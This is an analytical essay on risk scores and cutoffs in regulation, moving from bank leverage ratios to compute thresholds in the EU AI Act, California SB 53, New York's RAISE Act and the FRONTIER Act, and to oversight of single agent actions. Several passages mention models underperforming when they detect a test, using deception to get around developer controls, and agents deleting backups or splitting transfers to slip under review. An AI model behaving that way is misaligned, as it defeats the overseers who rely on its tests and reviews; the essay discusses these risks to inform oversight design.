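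The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7 per cent at the end of 2006 and later needed a rescue. A regression would have balanced that low ratio against other measures that made the bank look sound. The American bank Wachovia, however, had a leverage ratio of 5.6 per cent and failed because of its subprime mortgages, a risk that the leverage ratio ignores.

Aikman and colleagues then combined four measures in a short decision tree, with one cutoff at each step. It flagged 82 per cent of the failing banks but also 50 per cent of the survivors. Its hit rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the leverage ratio alone, and its false-alarm rate was 15 points higher, so the tree is better only if the hit rate counts almost twice as much. On banks left out of the fitting, trees did about as well as logistic regressions using the same measures.

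All this evidence comes from one crisis, and Aikman and colleagues chose the individual cutoffs with the same data they used to judge them. The leverage ratio also did less well among American banks, which already had to meet a minimum ratio, perhaps because regulating a measure changes what it reveals. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, but that both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

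A good predictor can also change behaviour when it becomes a requirement. The leverage ratio requires the same capital for a risky loan as for a safe one, so a bank may prefer the risky loan, which pays more. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability*, find that banks close to the minimum do take slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than makes up for it. The international bank rules, Basel III, use both the leverage ratio and a risk-weighted ratio. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) justify this with the principle that each policy objective needs its own tool. The risk-weighted ratio makes banks with riskier assets hold more capital, and the leverage ratio limits a bank's overall size relative to its capital.

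### Who loses when a score leaves things out

A rule's average accuracy may not show who bears its errors. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study scores that ignore some features and give everyone who matches on the rest the same average value. They assume that an applicant's quality depends only on the features, but that fewer members of a disadvantaged group have the features that lead to high quality. They prove that for every simplified score that averages together applicants of different quality, there is another score that never lowers and sometimes raises both the average quality of those admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group.

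One of their examples is a college that stops reading essays. Suppose it has 200 applicants with the same grades, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one, and admits 90. Applicants with strong essays have a quality of 10, and the others have a quality of 4. In the advantaged group, 60 applicants wrote strong essays, and in the disadvantaged group, 30 did.

| Whom the college admits | Average quality | Share from the disadvantaged group |
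|---|---|---|
| 90 at random, without reading essays | 6.7 | 50% |
| 90 from the advantaged group, without reading essays | 7.6 | 0% |
| Disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then others at random | 7.4 | 61% |
| Everyone with a strong essay | 10.0 | 33% |

The third policy is better than the first in both respects, as the theorem implies. The second policy illustrates another of their results. A college that reads the essays gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. Once it stops reading them, group membership becomes evidence about what the essays would have shown, and a college that cares only about quality will use it against the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial disparities in hiring grew after some places banned employers from asking about criminal records.

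The theorem does not imply that the most accurate score is also the fairest. In the example, admitting everyone with a strong essay gives the highest quality but lowers the disadvantaged group's share to a third. The third policy avoids this only by treating the two groups differently, which the law may forbid.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result counts against simple scores, not cutoffs, because every policy in their model ranks applicants by a score and admits those above a cutoff. Jung and colleagues also applied cutoffs to the two-fact score and the random forest. An overseer can therefore keep a cutoff and make the score more detailed, which recovers accuracy but makes it harder to check that the score measures the right thing.

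### When more detail is worth having

How much detail a score should have depends partly on how much data there is to fit it. Aikman and colleagues divide the error of a prediction into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Simple rules have more bias than complex ones because they ignore real differences, but less variance because they fit fewer chance patterns in the sample. For example, suppose an overseer estimates how often AI agents cause faults. The agents fall into ten groups of equal size, whose true fault rates average 10 per cent. The overseer can use one overall estimate or a separate estimate for each group.

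| Typical difference of a group from the average | Cases per group at which separate estimates become better |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | about 800 |
| 2 percentage points | about 200 |
| 5 percentage points | about 30 |

Complex rules can need an impractical amount of data. Aikman and colleagues cite an investment study in which an elaborate method of dividing money among 25 assets beat splitting it equally only with more than 3,000 months of data.

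More data help only if the future resembles the past. Aikman and colleagues simulated two bank capital rules using corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011. The simple rule required capital equal to 8% of loans, whatever the borrower. The complex rule estimated default rates from the previous five years and set capital so that losses should exceed it only once in 1,000 years. Losses exceeded capital ten times as often as intended under the complex rule, and never under the simple one.

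Part of the explanation is that the complex rule required only about two thirds as much capital. But when Aikman and colleagues scaled down another simple rule, based on credit ratings, until it required the same capital on average, it still did better than the complex one. Defaults come in clusters, and after a few calm years the complex rule no longer reflected the last cluster. With about 20 years of data, it met its target. But using a longer history also makes the rule slower to adapt if the economy changes permanently.

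The ranking reversed for the riskiest loans. Losses exceeded the flat requirement in 30 per cent of years, compared with 6 per cent for the complex rule, which required two to three times as much capital for these loans. A flat requirement works badly when some borrowers are very different from the rest.

The cost of a single large error matters too. For the whole portfolio, the complex rule saves about 2.7 of capital per 100 of loans. If capital costs 5 per cent a year, the saving is about 0.13 a year. A 1 per cent annual chance that losses exceed capital outweighs this saving if each such failure costs more than 13 per 100 of loans. The cost may be far higher when a bank's failure can set off a crisis.

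Aikman and colleagues reduced this danger by adding a simple floor to the complex rule, which then had to assume a default rate of at least half the historical average, no matter how low recent defaults had been. For all but the riskiest loans, losses then never exceeded capital, and the complex rule generally required less capital than the simple rules did. For the riskiest loans, the floor cut the number and size of the shortfalls by about a third.

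## Do the thresholds in current AI rules fit the conditions of the theory?

Aikman and colleagues could test their bank rules on nine decades of defaults. Legislators have no such record of AI disasters, so they have had to pick a score without knowing how well it predicts harm. Most have picked the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, its *training compute*. For language models, a common approximation is

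training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the cutoff in European law and below the one in California and New York.

A threshold on this or any other score fits the theory if risk rises with the score, outsiders can measure the score, developers can't easily manipulate it, and the cutoff changes as evidence comes in.

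### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Providers of models in this class, including open-source models, must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

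California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), all developers of frontier models must publish a short report when they release one and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The definition makes no exception for large models that their developers can show are harmless.

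New York adopted nearly the same rules in March 2026 by amending its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

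Several federal bills would also use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. One from September 2025 would have the Energy Department evaluate every model above it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require larger developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year, and licensed verifiers would also assess the largest developers. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and one of them has since revised it.

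| | Cutoff for the model | Cutoffs for larger developers | Who can change the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None | The Commission |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year | The legislature, with official advice every year from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year | The legislature, with official advice every year from 2028 |
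| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10²⁶ operations | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; for the top tier, $5 billion and $10 billion | The Commerce Department, upwards only |

### Triggers can use a rougher score

Nearly all these thresholds are triggers. Suppose an assessment costs 1 million dollars and would prevent a disaster causing 1 billion dollars in damage, the level above which a risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53. The assessment is worth its cost if the probability of disaster is above 0.001. If a regulator instead blocked the model and the public lost 500 million dollars in benefits, the probability would have to be above 0.5 to justify the ban. A regulator could therefore use a score that only separates models with a probability of 0.0001 from models with a probability of 0.01 to decide when to require an assessment, but not when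 to block a model.

Karlin and Rubin's theorem covers both decisions because each is a choice between two actions. The results about limits support these laws only indirectly. Alonso and colleagues, like Koh and Sanguanmoo, study what an agent should be free to do, but a developer that has filed its reports in California is free to continue, and a weakly optimistic developer will do so. The reports may still give a regulator evidence it would need to set a limit later.

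New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing is 1,000 dollars a day plus any assessment owed. This requirement does not limit how dangerous a model can be, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, which any large developer can supply.

Some triggers depend on events instead of scores. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. California counts the first two only if someone dies or is injured. These triggers respond to danger more directly than compute thresholds do, but they apply only to frontier models. California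 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for thresholds based on training compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, but they don't think it should determine which safeguards a model needs.

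Sara Hooker is more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones from a few years earlier. As a result, a fixed compute threshold picks out the wrong models.

Both accept that compute is an imperfect guide, so much of their disagreement depends on how many dangerous models are below the cutoff. Suppose 80 per cent of dangerous models are above it, and assessments catch 90 per cent of those they examine. Regulators then find 72 per cent of dangerous models, and even perfect assessments would raise this only to 80. The EU can also designate models below the cutoff. If the Commission found half of the dangerous ones there and sent them for assessment, the share would rise from 72 to 81 per cent.

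As training methods improve, a fixed compute cutoff is likely to cover a smaller share of the models with a given level of ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, abilities that took 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 became law would take 10²⁵ about 27 months later, or 17 to 47 months later across the full range.

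The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied an early example. Its model V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's cutoff. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

Still, among models built with similar methods at about the same time, the one with more compute is usually more capable, so the monotone condition may hold roughly within a year and fail over several years. A regulator could adjust for this by multiplying compute by an estimate of how much methods have improved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 used such a score, "effective compute", to decide when a new model needed a full assessment. But an outsider can't check the adjustment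 without knowing the developer's methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

### Operations that nobody counts

All the laws in the table count the operations used to train a model, but not those it performs when people use it. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations stays below the American cutoff even if it reasons for hours about every question, or if a thousand copies work on a problem together. This matters more than it did when legislators first chose these numbers, because developers have since found that models can solve harder problems when they use more computation on each one.

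*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also produce a capable model that falls below the thresholds. If a company uses a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a small one with 5 × 10²⁴, the small model may keep much of the large one's ability, but its own training is below every cutoff in the table. New York's original law covered distilled models whose compute cost more than 5 million dollars, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law has no such clause. In the EU, a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one did, according to Technology's Legal Edge, but that status depends on a much lower indicative cutoff of 10²³ operations and brings lighter duties.

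Developers will find it harder to evade the rules by splitting a training run into stages. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so three stages of 4 × 10²⁵ operations count as 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the cutoff. But three separate specialist models trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each would stay below it, even if the developer sold them as a single service.

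Companies could also split the work between them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2.4 × 10²⁴. The total is above the 10²⁵ cutoff, but the first company's own model was below it, and the second company doesn't become a provider by this criterion because its addition is only 30 per cent of the original. The criterion is only indicative, though, and the Commission could still designate the model.

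An outsider who knows a model's number of parameters and training tokens can work out its training compute, but leading developers often publish neither. Data centre records would provide a check. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's earlier bill SB 1047, which never became law, would have put duties on companies that supply computing power. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. SB 53 does require the officials who review its definitions each year to consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify that a model is covered.

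The penalties are also small. California's fines stop at 1 million dollars per violation. New York's amendment cut its maximum fines by 90 per cent, to 1 million for a first violation and 3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer with annual revenue of 500 million, a fine of 1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. If the state detects half of all violations, a first fine of 1 million deters a developer only from breaking duties that cost less than 500,000 dollars to fulfil. Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter developers more than the fines do.

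### Which way should the cutoff move?

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. These two reasons can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations more dangerous than earlier models trained with the same number, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies reach 10²⁵, so a regulator with a fixed staff may want to raise it.

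The research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. The paper also considers a moving cutoff at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which would cover about 15 new models a year. This cutoff would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it could exempt a model as dangerous as one it had covered three years earlier.

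SB 53 leans towards a moving cutoff of this kind. It requires a yearly review to recommend updates that keep the definition of a frontier model "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer, but the legislature removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

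The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the theory in its aim, because it requires a Commerce Department official to set the cutoff so that it covers the models that pose catastrophic risk and no others, taking better algorithms into account. Its method is further from the theory, because the official can raise the cutoff but not lower it. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The official would review the numbers at least every two years. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by seven eighths in two years.

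### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that regulators target companies instead of models, for example based on how much they spend on AI research and development. This could address risks that don't come from any single released model, such as a company using a dangerous model internally or failing to protect its weights from thieves. A company that spends billions on research would also stay covered if it switched from large training runs to distillation or longer reasoning.

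Spending is fairly easy to measure because companies keep accounts and auditors check them. A company can lower its reported spending only by doing less research or falsifying its books. But spending is only loosely linked to risk. A small company that cheaply copies a leading model and removes its safeguards may do great harm. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that models with downloadable weights are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so such copies can be capable.

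Revenue is a worse guide than spending because investors can fund a laboratory for years before it sells anything. New York's original law counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. The amended law uses revenue instead, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion and sells nothing is exempt from the heavier duties. It would also be exempt under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which requires both revenue and spending to exceed their cutoffs. A test that required only one of the two would cover this laboratory.

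These laws also differ from Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal because they apply their developer cutoffs in addition to the compute cutoff. A company that never trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier developer, however much it earns or spends. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid regulating smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praises it for concentrating on the few companies that build the most powerful models. Each additional condition serves that aim but also makes it more likely that a dangerous model is exempt.

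### Capability thresholds in company policies

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Companies usually describe these thresholds in words and judge whether a model has reached them using automated tests, trials with people and expert opinion.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two levels. A model reached "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. A model reached "Critical" if it opened a new kind of route to severe harm. A model at "High" needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needed them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decided.

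Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its tests were meant to give warning before a model reached one, and the company's own governance bodies reviewed the response. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. An overseer who acts on the highest probability in the ambiguity set reasons the same way. This reasoning suits cases where unnecessary safeguards do little harm compared with a missed danger.

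A capability test comes closer than compute to measuring danger, but outsiders rely on the developer for access and often for the results. A developer can get a low score by not trying hard to bring out what the model can do, and a model that detects the test may underperform without the developer's involvement. Bengio and colleagues call behaviour that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". They also note that developers increasingly use AI to run safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to check how their own oversight works.

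External auditors would help if they could run their own tests. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework does the easy part of the job, which is confirming that the company applied the cutoff. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties, but the legislature dropped a plan to require independent audits starting in 2030. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

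Company policies contain real limits, since they can forbid a release until safeguards are ready. But the developer can change these limits, whereas the limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's sandbox changes only with the regulator's evidence. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would then be responding to competition, even though its own model would be as dangerous as before. California requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer may be able to loosen the framework first.

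| Score | Does risk rise with it? | Can outsiders measure it? | Is it costly to manipulate? | Does the cutoff move with evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, among models of the same period | With access to training records | Yes for a single run, less so with distillation | Possible in the EU, slow or one-way in the US |
| Revenue or spending | Weakly | Yes, from accounts | Yes | Slow or one-way |
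| Capability tests | Most directly | Only with access to the model | Often not | Yes, but the developer moves it |

No score meets all four conditions, and compute and capability tests fail different ones. That favours Heim and Koessler's order, in which regulators first use compute to decide which developers must open their models to testing. Regulators should then use the test results to decide what those developers may do.

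### Bills that would set limits

Two bills from the week of 4 December 2026 go beyond triggers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

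The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. This is the closest of these proposals to an adaptive sandbox, because the government's own evaluators could supply the evidence for moving the limit. An EU sandbox under Article 57 sets no such cap. But companies would specify the bounds, so the proposal closely matches an adaptive sandbox only if CAISI can reject bounds that are too loose. A bound on growth in capabilities also needs a score that neither the developer nor the model can keep artificially low. A bound on inputs such as compute is easier to enforce, but better algorithms could still increase capabilities within it.

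Most of the draft bill's measures would start only after 18 months, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall by almost four fifths over those 18 months, so any compute threshold in the bill would be out of date before it applied.

### Oversight of single actions

A compute threshold applies to a model in the same way whether the model is writing a poem or moving money. The Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also covers what happens after release. It calls for practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk from biological and chemical misuse, and for clear "red lines" that developers can apply to loss of control. A companion report on AI agents lists ten principles, including least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight.

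Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. It directly limits what the agent can do, so the results on delegation apply to it more directly than to anything in SB 53. An operator who can't predict what an agent will do when its first choice is blocked should avoid gaps in the set of permitted actions that could push the agent towards a worse one.

Human oversight of single actions needs a score of its own. The operator has to consider how likely an action is to go wrong and how much harm it would do, which depends on how sensitive the data or system is and on whether anyone can undo the damage. Suppose an agent wants to delete a set of customer records and then to email a similar set to a supplier. Each action has a 2 per cent chance of being a mistake, and each mistake would do harm of 20,000 if nobody repaired it. A backup would undo 95 per cent of the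 harm from the deletion, and nothing would undo the email. The expected losses are

deletion: 0.02 × 20,000 × 0.05 = 20;

email: 0.02 × 20,000 = 400.

If a review costs 50, the operator should review the email and let the deletion through. Both actions come from the same model, with the same training compute and test results, so a threshold on either measure would treat them alike, as would a cutoff on the probability of a mistake.

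This score is defined to rise with the danger, and an operator can move the cutoff as incidents accumulate. But the score is easy to get wrong. If the agent can also delete the backup, the expected loss from the deletion is 400 as well. The agent may also split one large transfer into a hundred small ones that each fall below the cutoff, so the operator has to add up related actions before scoring them. And if the agent supplies its own estimate of the risk, it controls whether anyone reviews its actions.
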